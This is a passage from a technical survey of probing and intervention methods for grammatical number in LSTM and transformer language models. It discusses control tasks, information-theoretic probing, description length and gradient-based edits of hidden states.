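A suffix combines number and case, so a wrong suffix can still have the right number, which explains part of this result. If the network puts *-ek* on a plural direct object that needs *-ak*, only the case is wrong, and a classifier that decodes "plural" from the network's state agrees with its output. But this can't explain the whole result. If both accuracies refer to the same words, the two classifiers were both right on at least 74.7 + 69.7 − 100 = 44.4% of them. Number and case together determine the suffix, so for those words the state contained enough information to get the suffix right.

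Two things weaken the conclusion. First, Ravfogel and colleagues do not report how often guessing the most common answer would be right for the failed words. If it would be right about as often as for the successful words, the classifiers beat it by only seven or eight points. Second, the classifiers were nonlinear, with two hidden layers of 100 and 50 units, which gave them some capacity to compute a property that the network itself had not computed.

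Another experiment by Ravfogel and colleagues shows how much the type of classifier can matter. They compared a linear classifier with one that had a single hidden layer, using sentences that contained one of three common verb forms. Each classifier used the state at a noun to predict whether the nearest verb in the sentence was the noun's own verb. The last column gives the accuracy of always choosing the more common answer, over successes and failures together.

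| Verb form | Classifier | Suffix wrong | Suffix right | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *da* (is) | Linear | 56.2% | 70.2% | 62.4% |
| *da* (is) | One hidden layer | 69.3% | 75.6% | 62.4% |
| *zen* (was) | Linear | 52.8% | 66.5% | 61.9% |
| *zen* (was) | One hidden layer | 71.5% | 75.4% | 61.9% |
| *ziren* (were) | Linear | 57.8% | 70.1% | 59.8% |
| *ziren* (were) | One hidden layer | 72.3% | 77.8% | 59.8% |

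The linear classifier's accuracy was 12 to 14 points lower where the network had chosen the wrong suffix, and fell below the score from always guessing the most common answer. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that the network may fail on these words because it has not identified which verb they belong to. But a classifier with one hidden layer narrowed the gap to between four and six points, recovering most of the information that had seemed to be missing. That information may have been in the hidden state all along, in a form that no single direction captures, or the larger classifier may have computed the answer from other information in the state about the word.

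## Why an accurate classifier does not show that the model uses the information

The Basque experiments did not show whether the larger classifier extracted an answer stored in the network or computed the answer itself. Even if a network stores the answer, its output might not depend on it.

### Memorising random labels

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn by itself. Their main example was part-of-speech tagging, where the probe labels each word as a singular noun, a plural noun, an adjective or one of 42 other categories. The probe's inputs were hidden states from ELMo, a 2018 language model with two bidirectional LSTM layers.

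Hewitt and Liang designed a control task for comparison. They assigned each word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag and used that tag wherever the word occurred, so *key* might always be an adjective and *keys* always a preposition. Knowledge of English doesn't help with this task, so the probe has to recognise each word from its hidden state and memorise its tag. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

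| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One much smaller hidden layer | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Compared with the linear probe, the probe with a large hidden layer was 0.1 points more accurate on the real tags and 21.6 points more accurate on the random ones. A probe that memorises arbitrary tags this well may be memorising many of the real ones too, so its 97.3% is weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's 97.2%. Shrinking the hidden layer restored much of the selectivity, the gap between accuracy on real and random tags, with almost no loss of accuracy on the real ones. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and was the most popular way to restrain a probe, did not help.

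The larger probe often got number wrong in names such as *Environmental Systems Co.*, tagging *Systems* as a plural proper noun where the treebank has a singular one. Hewitt and Liang suspect that it detected "plural" and "proper noun" separately and combined them itself. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) draw the opposite lesson, arguing that more complex probes are less likely to mislead about what a hidden state contains because they make fewer errors overall. They also ask why a probe should lose credit for memorising, since people also have to memorise much of a language, including irregular plurals such as *children*.

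Another difficulty is that accuracy on random tags depends on the hidden states as well as the probe. The linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags from ELMo's first layer and 96.6% from its second, but it also got 71.2% of the random tags right from the first layer and only 65.2% from the second, so its selectivity was higher on the second, at 31.4. Hewitt and Liang attribute this to the word's identity being easier to read from the first layer, which may also account for that layer's small lead on the real tags. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on random labels. Its method, which probes a model by prompting it, got 74.5% of random tags right. It ranked as the worst probe in the comparison by selectivity, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

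Selectivity is still a standard check. A November 2026 review, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, takes high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property. But a control task rules out only the shortcut it imitates. Memorising words would help a number probe at *keys* but not at *cabinet*, which can follow a singular or a plural subject. The likelier shortcut there is to predict the opposite of the nearest noun's number.

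*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shows how to adapt the control. Its probes predict whether copying a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning into another run will succeed. Copies from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, by an average of 0.284 AUC for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

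The equivalent for agreement would be to shuffle the subject-number labels among sentences whose second nouns have the same number. In a test set where the second noun always differs in number from the subject, this shuffle changes nothing, so selectivity is zero, which reveals the flaw in the test set.

### What the hidden state keeps from the sentence

Pimentel and colleagues reject the distinction between reading information and learning the task. They treat probing as an estimate of mutual information,

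$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R),$$

where $T$ is the property and $R$ the hidden state. $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the property before seeing the state, and $H(T \mid R)$ is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's expected loss can't be lower than $H(T \mid R)$, so $H(T)$ minus the loss is a minimum for the information in the state. For example, if half the subjects are plural, $H(T)$ is 1 bit, and a probe with a loss of 0.3 bits per sentence shows that the state contains at least 0.7 bits. A better probe gives a tighter estimate. Pimentel and colleagues therefore recommend the best-performing probe, whatever its size.

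They then prove that the quantity itself says nothing about what the model has learned. According to the data-processing inequality, no computation $f$ on a signal $X$ can add information about anything else:

$$I(T; f(X)) \le I(T; X).$$

BERT computes its vectors from the sentence $S$ in a fixed way, so the vectors can't contain more information about $T$ than the sentence does. They can't contain less either, if every sentence produces different vectors. In that case some function turns the vectors back into the sentence, and the inequality applies to that function too. The result is

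$$I(T; \text{BERT}(S)) = I(T; S).$$

If we ignore rounding, two different sentences are extremely unlikely to produce exactly the same vectors, and the proof of this doesn't depend on anything BERT learned in training. A perfect probe would therefore measure how well an English sentence determines whether its subject is singular or plural, and its result would be the same for any network that gives different sentences different vectors.

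Pimentel and colleagues showed that real probes are far from perfect. They compared multilingual BERT with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context, in eleven languages. BERT's hidden states identify the word, so in theory they contain at least as much information about its part of speech as fastText's vectors do. But the probes' estimates of this information were higher for BERT in only five languages. In Turkish, BERT's estimate was 0.13 bits lower because the probe had too little data to learn the mapping. When the task was to label the grammatical relation between two words, BERT did better in every language, but by at most 12%. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should study how easily a probe can extract information, and they leave open how to measure that ease.

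Zhu and Rudzicz (2020) defended control tasks in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* by showing that randomising the labels and randomising the hidden states are equivalent controls. The two camps therefore disagree more about what a probe should measure than about baselines.

### Information that a limited decoder can extract

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from encrypted messages. An intercepted message has high mutual information with the enemy's plans, because unlimited computation could decrypt it. To someone who can't break the code it is worthless. They therefore define information relative to a set $V$ of permitted predictors, such as all logistic classifiers. Each predictor $f$ assigns probabilities to the possible values of $Y$, either after seeing $X$ or without seeing anything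 (written $\varnothing$). The remaining uncertainty is the lowest average loss that any predictor in the set can reach:

$$H_V(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in V} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[x](y)\right].$$

V-information is the reduction in this uncertainty from seeing $X$:

$$I_V(X \to Y) = H_V(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_V(Y \mid X).$$

The set $V$ must include predictors that ignore $X$, so V-information is never negative. If $V$ contains every possible function, V-information equals ordinary mutual information.

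Suppose that half of the subjects are plural and that units B and C are each +1 or −1. B and C have the same sign after a plural subject and opposite signs after a singular one, and the two possible sign combinations in each case are equally common. Neither unit alone reveals the number, nor does any weighted sum of them. A third unit, A, is +1 for plural and −1 for singular, but has the wrong sign 10% of the time, at random. The table gives the information about number in bits, with logistic classifiers as $V$.

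| Hidden state | Mutual information | V-information |
|---|---|---|
| B and C | 1 | 0 |
| A, B and C | 1 | 0.53 |
| A, B, C and a new unit equal to B × C | 1 | 1 |

A linear probe would score 50%, 90% and 100% on these states. Between the second and third rows, the network has added no mutual information, but it has made grammatical number easy to read. Computation can therefore create V-information, although the data-processing inequality prevents it from creating mutual information. This answers the objection that probing is pointless, because layers that all preserve the sentence can still differ in what a limited decoder can extract.

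However, the value depends on the choice of $V$. Linear predictors are a natural choice for the top layer of an LSTM at the last word before the verb, because the output layer is also linear. The layers after a middle layer of a transformer can compute much more complicated functions, and nobody knows in advance which ones they compute.

### How much effort the probe needs

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how many bits it takes to send someone the labels if the recipient already has the hidden states. This avoids choosing a single level of probe complexity. The sender can use a probe to compress the labels, but the bits needed to communicate the probe count toward the total, which is called the description length. If the property has a clear pattern in the hidden states, a simple probe or a few examples will be enough to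 find it, and the description length will be small.

One way to calculate it, the online code, never sends the probe. The sender transmits the first $t_1$ labels without compression, at $\log_2 K$ bits each for $K$ classes. Sender and recipient then train identical probes on those labels, use them to encode the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. A label to which the current probe gives probability $p$ costs $-\log_2 p$ bits. If $B_i$ is the $i$-th of $S$ blocks and $q_i$ is the probe trained on all the blocks before it, the length is

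$$L = t_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{i=2}^{S} \sum_{j \in B_i} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_i(y_j \mid x_j)},$$

where $x_j$ is a hidden state and $y_j$ its label.

Here is an invented example with 800 singular/plural labels and hidden states from two models:

| Labels | Bits per label, model A | Bits per label, model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 101–200 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 201–400 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 401–800 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
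| Total bits | 250 | 390 |

The probes do equally well on the last block, so comparing their final losses would show no difference. But the description length shows that grammatical number is much easier to learn from model A. The alternative, a variational code, directly counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights and removes units that take more bits to describe than they save.

Voita and Titov applied both the variational and online codes to Hewitt and Liang's tasks. For ELMo's word vectors before context is added, the variational code took 163,000 bits for the real tags and 267,000 for the random ones, and the online code gave a similar result. Yet a probe with two hidden layers scored 93.7% on the real tags and 96.3% on the random ones, so accuracy alone would suggest that the vectors encode the random tags better. Across ten probe sizes, accuracy was higher for the random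 tags eight times, but their description length was never shorter.

This largely removes the need to tune a probe by hand, and researchers still use the method, for example in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026). It also separates trained from untrained networks better than accuracy does. On a larger tagging dataset, a probe on the first layer of a trained ELMo scored 97.8%, compared with 95.7% for a version with random weights above the word vectors. The variational codes differed more, taking 209,000 bits for the trained network and 273,000 for the random one.

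### Linear or more powerful probes

Linear probes have less capacity to compute an answer the model never computed, and they were the most selective probes in Hewitt and Liang's experiments. But a model may encode properties in ways that no single direction captures, and a linear probe can miss these. Even after Hewitt and Liang tuned both probes for selectivity, a probe with two hidden layers scored 92.8% on the harder task of finding which word each word depends on, compared with 91.0% for the simplest probe.

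*Pareto Probing* (2020) recommends reporting accuracy and complexity together, because a researcher can game either measure alone, using a huge probe to maximize accuracy or one that always gives the same answer to minimize complexity. Complexity is also hard to define. Pimentel and colleagues point out that counting layers isn't enough, because a single hidden layer with enough units can approximate any function.

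Part of the dispute is about what probes are for. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, distinguishes two uses. A probe can help a researcher find the layers where a property is easy to extract, and a deliberately weak probe is good for this even if the model decodes the property in a more complex way. A probe can also stand in for the later layers, as a guess at how they decode the state. It should then resemble those layers, which may or may not favour a linear probe.

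### Encoding a property without needing it

Selectivity, V-information and description length are all computed from hidden states and labels. None of them takes the model's output into account, so no score on these measures can show that the model uses the information.

In the LSTM's output layer, for example, the log-probability gap between *are* and *is* depends on $(w_{are} - w_{is}) \cdot h_t$. Suppose $h_t$ has two entries, $w_{are} - w_{is} = (2, 0)$, and only the second entry differs between singular and plural subjects. A linear probe can then read number from $h_t$ perfectly, with high selectivity, 1 bit of V-information and a short code, but the subject's number has no effect on the choice of verb because the second entry is multiplied by 0.

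Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether trained networks encode properties that their task doesn't require. The networks learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. One group trained on 102,452 sentence pairs in which every subject was singular, so the subject's number could not help them choose an answer. A second group trained on an equally large sample of ordinary pairs. Ravichander and colleagues then froze the networks and trained probes to predict the subject's number from a single vector for each sentence. Guessing would score 50%, and the probes could not succeed by memorising words, because the relevant test words did not appear in the training set.

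| How the bidirectional LSTM made the sentence vector | Trained on ordinary subjects | Trained on singular subjects only |
|---|---|---|
| Last hidden state | 81.5% | 78.9% |
| Average of hidden states | 79.5% | 78.8% |
| Maximum of each unit | 78.6% | 79.5% |

Classifiers could identify number almost as accurately from networks that did not need number to distinguish the answers. Some of this information came from word vectors trained earlier on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead, accuracy for the last hidden state fell, but it was again nearly the same for the two groups of networks (69.1% and 68.8%).

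The singular-only data were imperfect. Ravichander and colleagues sorted sentences with an automatic parser, and their labels for subject number matched the probing benchmark's only 88% of the time. Objects could also be plural, so the networks still had reason to distinguish singular from plural nouns. A synthetic experiment avoids both problems. Networks had to judge whether two strings of *a*s and *b*s began with the same letter, and a random half of the strings also contained a *c* later on. The *c* had no bearing on the answer, but a probe could detect it well above chance. Smaller networks encoded less information about the *c*, perhaps because they had less room for it.

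A language model needs number to choose between *is* and *are*, but these results make it risky to infer that the copy of number at a particular word and layer affects that choice. A transformer's hidden state at *cabinet* might encode the plural of *keys* while an attention head at the last word gets the number directly from *keys*. Ravichander and colleagues did not test transformers, but Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, cites experiments in which erasing information that a probe could decode accurately did not always have a large effect on the model's predictions.

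### What success and failure rule out

If grammatical number influences the verb through a hidden state, that state must contain information about number. But a state can contain this information without the model using it. An accurate probe shows that the information is there and gives one way to extract it, which helps in deciding where to intervene.

Although Ravichander and colleagues suggest that a negative result can be more meaningful than a positive one, a failed probe rules out only encodings that a probe of its kind could have learned from the available data. For example, a linear probe on units B and C scores 50%, but the next layer might multiply their values and recover the grammatical number exactly. Millière describes probing as an upper bound on the relevant information a model could use, which holds only if the probe decodes the state at least as well as the rest of the model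 can. Otherwise, as Pimentel and colleagues' derivation implies, the probe's score is only a lower bound on what the state contains.

### When activations represent number

Harding sets out three conditions for saying that activations represent a property, drawing on the philosophy of cognitive science. Applied to the subject's number, they are:

1. *Information*: the activations carry information about the subject's number.
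2. *Use*: the model uses that information to choose the verb form.
3. *Misrepresentation*: the activations for a particular sentence can get the number wrong.

A probe that succeeds on new sentences satisfies the first condition. This condition is easy to meet because hidden states preserve so much information, so the evidence that the model uses the information must come mostly from the other two.

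Showing that a model uses information about number requires an intervention that reduces that information and leaves everything else alone. Harding measures the reduction by how much the probes' uncertainty rises. If a probe gave "plural" a probability of 95% before the intervention and 50% afterwards, its uncertainty rose from 0.29 bits to 1 bit. Uncertainty must rise for every successful probe that could plausibly stand in for the rest of the model, while probes for other properties should give nearly the same outputs as before. The model's performance should then get worse in the expected way. After *the man with the children*, a model that gave *is* 99% and *are* 1% should now give each about 50%. If it switched to 99% *was* and 1% *were*, its predictions might be worse, but it would still distinguish singular from plural.

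An intervention on number information must leave other properties alone, or it can produce a false positive. If it also scrambles the model's information about sentence structure, the model might choose between singular and plural verbs at random because it can no longer identify *man*, rather than *children*, as the head of the subject. The change in output would look exactly like the effect of losing number information.

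To test whether a model misrepresents a property, a researcher corrects the activations and checks whether the output improves. For example, a model might prefer *is* after *the keys to the cabinet*, while a probe on its hidden state outputs "singular". If shifting the hidden state until the probe outputs "plural" makes the model prefer *are*, with other properties unchanged, then the state had misrepresented the number of *keys*. If the state had merely lacked the information, the probe's output would have been uncertain rather than wrong.

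No experiment can check every probe or every other property, so Harding treats the evidence as a matter of degree. Researchers can train several probes for each property and compare the intervention with random changes of the same size. In present-tense English text, "the subject is plural" and "a plural verb is coming" are nearly always true together. If no intervention can change one without the other, there may be no definite answer as to which one the activations represent. Harding offers the three conditions as building blocks for a theory of representation rather than a strict definition.

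Millière applies the same three conditions to published experiments. Successful probes are evidence that a model contains information about grammatical number. Some models do worse when researchers remove this information, which is evidence that they use it, and some do better when researchers correct it, which is evidence that they had misrepresented number. Millière concludes that such interventions provide "preliminary evidence" that language models represent syntactic features. The caution is reasonable, because an intervention that changes a number probe's output can change other properties too, and a better or worse choice of verb doesn't show which change caused it.

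## Nudging the hidden state with the classifier's gradient

In 2018, Giulianelli and colleagues used their classifiers to change the LSTM's state as well as to read it. Number had been harder to read from the state at the subject in sentences where the model later chose the wrong verb. They therefore pushed the state at that word toward the correct number and checked whether the model then chose the right verb.

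### One step toward the correct number

They trained four classifiers, one each for the hidden activation and the memory cell in both layers. The training sentences had the same layout as those for the temporal generalisation matrix, with one attractor between subject and verb. The sentences to repair came from the test set of Gulordava and colleagues. For each one, they

1. ran the LSTM up to and including the subject, then stopped it;
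2. applied the classifiers to the hidden activations and memory cells to predict the number of the main verb;
3. computed the error, meaning the difference between the prediction and the correct number;
4. computed the gradient of that error with respect to the activations, which gives the direction in which the error grows fastest;
5. moved the activations a small step the opposite way;
6. let the LSTM read the rest of the sentence from the edited state, and compared the probabilities of the two verb forms.

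Training a classifier changes its weights and leaves the activations alone. This procedure does the reverse.

The paper names the update only as the "delta rule", with a step size $\eta = 0.5$ chosen by trial and error. The following derivation is therefore an illustration, which assumes the logistic classifier and the loss given earlier. Write $L$ for the loss on one sentence and $s = w \cdot h + b$ for the classifier's score, so that $p = \sigma(s)$. The slope of $\sigma$ is $p(1-p)$, so the derivative of $L$ with respect to $s$ simplifies to $p - y$. The derivative of $s$ with respect to $h$ is $w$. Multiplying the two gives the gradient, and a step against it gives the new state:

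$$\nabla_h L = (p - y)\,w, \qquad h' = h + \eta\,(y - p)\,w.$$

The state moves only along the classifier's direction $w$, toward plural if $y = 1$ and toward singular if $y = 0$. The step is longest when the classifier gives the correct label a probability near 0, and it shrinks toward zero as that probability approaches 1.

For example, if $w = (2, -1)$, $b = 0$, $h = (0.1, 0.6)$ and the correct answer is "plural", the score is $0.2 - 0.6 = -0.4$, so the classifier gives "plural" a probability of 0.40. The step is $0.5 \times 0.60 \times (2, -1) = (0.6, -0.3)$, which moves the state to $(0.7, 0.3)$. The new score is 1.1, and the probability of "plural" rises to 0.75.

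The strength of the edit depends on the loss as well as the rate of 0.5. If the error is half the squared difference between $y$ and $p$, the step shrinks by a further factor of $p(1-p)$, and the same example reaches only 0.49.

The edit can also create a state that the LSTM would never reach by reading a sentence. Corresponding entries of the hidden activation and memory cell normally have the same sign, but editing the two vectors separately can give them opposite signs.

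### Three sentences and eighteen

Accuracy rose on both versions of the test. The percentages imply the following counts.

| Sentences | Total | Right without the edit | Right with the edit | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 41 | 32 (78.1%) | 35 (85.4%) | 3 |
| Nonsense | 369 | 261 (70.7%) | 279 (75.6%) | 18 |

Giulianelli and colleagues give word-by-word figures for one sentence, *An official estimate issued in 2003 suggests*. Without the edit, the model gave the incorrect *suggest* a slightly higher probability than *suggests*, but the edit reversed this order. If the figures are natural logarithms, the log-probability advantage of *suggests* rose from −0.08 bits to 1.07 bits. Nearly all of the change came from *suggest*, whose probability roughly halved, while the probability of *suggests* rose by about 6%. The words in between hardly changed; *in* and *2003* each became about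 2% less probable. A comparison on a small corpus also showed no strong effect on the model's predictions in general.

The two verb forms were almost tied for this sentence before the edit, so a small push was enough to reverse the preference. The reversal counts as a complete success in the accuracy score, and the paper does not report the average change in the gap.

The evidence looks weaker in counts than in percentages. If the edit repaired three original sentences and spoiled none, the result is as likely by chance as three coin flips all landing the same way, which happens a quarter of the time. The gain of 18 nonsense sentences is more convincing, but these sentences come in groups of nine that share one original's structure. Two originals whose nine variants all switched to the right verb would produce the whole gain. The edit may also have repaired more than 18 sentences while spoiling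 others.

Most of the errors remained, even though the edit used the correct answer. The net reduction was three of the nine errors on the original sentences and 18 of the 108 on the nonsense ones. Giulianelli and colleagues describe the effect on the verb as very large, which overstates these results. The improvement is probably real, because both sets improved, but its size on new sentences is uncertain.

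The classifiers' accuracy at later words is better evidence, because the edit was bound to improve their accuracy at the subject. They remained more accurate as the LSTM processed the rest of the sentence, in some cases by a growing margin. Accuracy also improved on the gates, which the network computed from the altered state without any direct edit. The classifiers had learned to read number from ordinary runs, so the network seems to have carried the edited number forward in the form it normally uses.

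### What a push toward a known answer can show

The update uses the correct answer, $y$, so it supplies information that the model may not have had. A higher score is therefore evidence that moving the state along $w$ affects the verb, but it doesn't show whether the unedited model relies on its own position along $w$.

Suppose a hidden state has two entries. The first encodes the subject's number, but the rest of the network does not use it. The second is unrelated to number in ordinary sentences, but raising it makes plural verbs more likely. A classifier might learn $w = (3, 0.5)$, where the small second weight comes from a chance correlation in its training sentences. The edit then raises the second entry when the correct verb is plural and lowers it when the correct verb is singular. Accuracy improves, even though the unedited model never uses the number information in the first entry.

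Even a random direction can raise accuracy in this way. Suppose we replace $w$ in the step with a random vector of the same length, and moving along it happens to favour plural verbs. Moving forward for plural subjects and backward for singular ones then improves accuracy on both. About half of all random directions should raise accuracy a little, and the other half should lower it. A control would repeat the edit with many random vectors and check whether the classifier's direction improves accuracy more than nearly all of them. Giulianelli and colleagues report no such control, though it became common in later work on erasing features.

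The classifier's direction would probably have passed a comparison with random directions of the same size. In a layer of 650 units, a random vector of length 1 typically has a component of only $1/\sqrt{650}$, or about 0.04, along any particular direction, so most random pushes would barely affect the verb. However, trained directions can fail this comparison. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested seven ways of choosing a direction that would make a model answer more questions correctly, including a probe's weight vector and the gradient of a probe's score. None consistently helped on new questions. One trained edit raised the reward during training, but on 12 new tasks it did no better than a random direction of the same size. The evaluations were small, but without the random comparison, the training result alone would have looked like a success.

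Two other tests would have helped further to distinguish the explanations. The first is to push the state toward the *wrong* number, which should make the model fail on sentences it had handled correctly. The second is to reverse the state's own position along $w$, regardless of the correct answer, which would test whether the model depends on the information it had stored there.

In *Language Models as Models of Language*, Millière reads such improvements as evidence of misrepresentation. That reading holds here only if the classifier gave the wrong number in the sentences that the edit repaired. If it had already given the right number with 60% confidence, the edit strengthened a weak signal rather than correcting a wrong one. The average accuracies don't distinguish these cases. Researchers also disagree about whether misrepresentation matters here. *Representation in large language models*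 (2025) accepts conditions close to Harding's on information and use but omits the third, misrepresentation, arguing that it isn't needed to diagnose whether something is a representation.

### Two valid readings of one sentence

Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021), in *What if This Modified That?*, avoided the problem of the known answer by using ambiguous sentences, whose two possible structures require different verb numbers. In *The woman saw the boy and the dog [blank] falling*, the blank can be *were*, if she saw both of them falling, or *was*, if *the dog was falling* is a separate clause.

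They trained probes to predict syntactic structure from the hidden states of a large version of BERT. One kind of probe predicted the distance between two words, meaning the number of links between them in a diagram of the sentence's grammar. The other predicted each word's depth in the diagram. To edit a state, they chose one of the two structures and followed the gradient of the probe's error until 5,000 steps in a row brought no improvement. They then passed the edited state through BERT's remaining layers.

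Across 243 such sentences, edits made with the most complex distance probe gave plural verbs more probability when they were toward the plural structure than when they were toward the singular one, in layers 4 to 21. The depth probe produced no consistent effect, even though it also predicted depth well. A second set of 60 sentences, such as *When the dog scratched the vet [blank] ran*, gave similar results. There, the edits shifted BERT's predictions between adverbs like *immediately* and nouns or pronouns like *she*.

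Each sentence received two edits by the same method, so general damage common to both can't explain the difference in their effects. Comparing the two edits is therefore a stronger test than comparing an edited state with an untouched one.

Gradient steps can also fool a classifier. In an adversarial attack on an image classifier, for example, changes too small for people to notice make it mislabel a picture. Tucker and colleagues reply that their edits move between two valid interpretations and that they look for changes in the model's output as well as the probe's. This reply supports their positive results, since there is no reason to expect an edit that fooled only the probe to move the verb in the right direction. It is weaker for negative results, because such an edit could leave the model's output unchanged. When they repeated the experiment on a BERT model trained to answer questions,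 the choice of structure had no clear effect, and they suggested that this model might not use syntax.

Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022) found another explanation in *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* The gradient $(p - y)w$ is zero wherever the probe's weight is zero. If a model stores the same information twice, a probe may learn to read one copy while the model uses the other. The edit then changes only the copy the probe reads, and the output stays the same.

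They estimated that in the ordinary BERT, the first half of each state contained 2.2 nats of information about a word's depth (a nat is 1.44 bits) and the second half 2.6, while the whole state contained only 2.7, so nearly everything in one half was also in the other. They then trained probes with dropout on the input, hiding random entries of the state so that a probe had to learn to read every copy of the information.

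Editing with these dropout probes had clear effects where the earlier probes had failed. Edits using the depth probe now shifted BERT's choice of verb, and edits to the question-answering model changed its answers. But dropout had made the probes less accurate, so the most accurate probes weren't the most effective for editing a state.

As in the 2018 experiment, they also tried edits that supplied the correct structure. To answer *The person saw the keys by the cabinet which was green. What was green?*, a model has to use the number of *was*. On 288 questions like this, the edits improved the question-answering model's score. None of the edits had much effect on two models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Either these models don't use this information, or the probes still missed the form in which they use it.

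Duplicated information might also explain some of the errors that survived the edit to the LSTM.

### Side effects

Harding's test also requires an edit to leave other properties unchanged. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) measured this in BERT on the Wikipedia agreement sentences. They edited the state at the blank by following the gradient of a nonlinear probe for the subject's number, with a limit on how far each entry could move. They then used two separately trained probes, one to check whether the subject's number had reversed and the other to check whether the number of the noun just before the blank, such as *keys* in *the boy with the keys*, had stayed the same.

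In BERT's final layer, three versions of the gradient method brought the average probability of the intended subject number to between 0.73 and 0.89, but they also shifted the second probe's output by 60 to 63% of the largest possible amount. So an edit meant for *boy* also changed much of what the state encoded about *keys*. Gradient edits did better in layers 1 to 9, where they had the best balance, among the methods compared, between changing the intended property and preserving the other. Giulianelli and colleagues had no second probe to check for such side effects, and their comparison of word probabilities could easily miss a change to another grammatical property.

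One response is to choose the direction without a probe. Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, followed the gradient of the difference between the model's logits for the two verb forms. In the final layer, that gradient is $w_{are} - w_{is}$, the difference between the output vectors of the two words. A step in this direction raises the logit difference more than a step of the same length in any other direction.

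They tested the method on the Wikipedia sentences with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. A separate probe assigned the intended subject number an average probability of 0.94, and its reading for the other noun moved by 19% of the maximum. The two probe-gradient methods did worse on both measures. Their average probabilities were 0.54 and 0.58, and they moved the other noun's reading by 59% and 67% of the maximum.

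The improvement makes the result harder to interpret. An edit along $w_{are} - w_{is}$ changes the verb by construction, so the change in the verb is no longer evidence of anything. The output of a probe for the *subject's* number also changed, which is still informative. That could mean that the model's verb preference and its representation of the subject's number share a direction, or only that a final-layer probe trained to detect a plural subject mostly detects that a plural verb is coming.

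### Reflecting the state across one axis

In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) studied six models, from the small GPT-2 to the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. For each prompt, Schiffman took the hidden state at the last word and the gradient of a verb score, which adds the scores of *are* and *were* and subtracts those of *is* and *was*. A matrix decomposition then found directions along which the states vary between prompts and which also affect the verb score. In every model, a single direction in a late layer dominated.

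If $q$ is this direction, scaled to length 1, and $\mu$ is the average state, the intervention is

$$h' = h - 2s\,[(h - \mu) \cdot q]\,q.$$

With $s = 1$, a state 1.5 units to the plural side of the average moves to 1.5 units on the singular side, and its components perpendicular to $q$ don't change. The state's own position along the axis determines which way it moves, and the formula doesn't use the correct answer, so this intervention provides the test that the 2018 experiment lacked.

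The table gives the AUC of the verb score, which is how often a prompt with a plural subject scores higher than one with a singular subject.

| Model | Unedited | Only the axis kept | Axis removed | Axis reflected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| LLaMA-3.1 8B | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
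| Gemma-2 9B | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.21 | 0.08 |

After *The key next to the cabinets*, reflection cut the probability of *is* from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised that of *are* from 0.06 to 0.75. The log-probability gap went from about 3.1 bits in favour of the correct verb, *is*, to 6.2 bits against it.

If removing the axis had removed all information about number, the models should have been guessing, scoring 0.5. They scored 0.10 to 0.24, so the rest of the state still affected the verb, in the wrong direction. The likely cause is the attractor, which had the opposite number from the subject in the main set of prompts. Keeping only the axis would remove the attractor's influence, which would also explain why it gave better scores than the unedited models. In Schiffman's controls, where the two nouns varied independently, the axis passed both the removal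 test and the keep-only test, while the model's own output direction passed only the keep-only test. The axis was also very close to the difference between the average plural and average singular states, which is a much simpler way to find it.

Schiffman then applied the reflection while the models generated text. Before each word, the procedure checked whether *is*, *are*, *was* or *were* was likely to come next. If so, it made a small trial edit to measure the effect on the verb preference, then set $s$ just high enough to reverse that preference. GPT-2 Medium continued the opening of the Declaration of Independence with "all men is created equal, that they is endowed". Errors such as "artificial intelligence have" are more telling than the reversal of *is* and *are*, because the procedure adjusted the edit until *is* and *are* reversed, whereas neither *has* nor *have* was used to choose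 the axis or the strength of the edit.

The axis therefore affects more than one pair of verbs. But it lies at the last word before the verb and close to the output, in the final layer of Gemma-2 and in layer 62 of 64 in Qwen2.5. There, a model may already have turned the subject's number into a preference for plural verbs. Giulianelli and colleagues edited the LSTM at the subject, at least three words earlier, so their change had to persist through the words in between to affect the verb.

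## Erasing number and syntax from the hidden state

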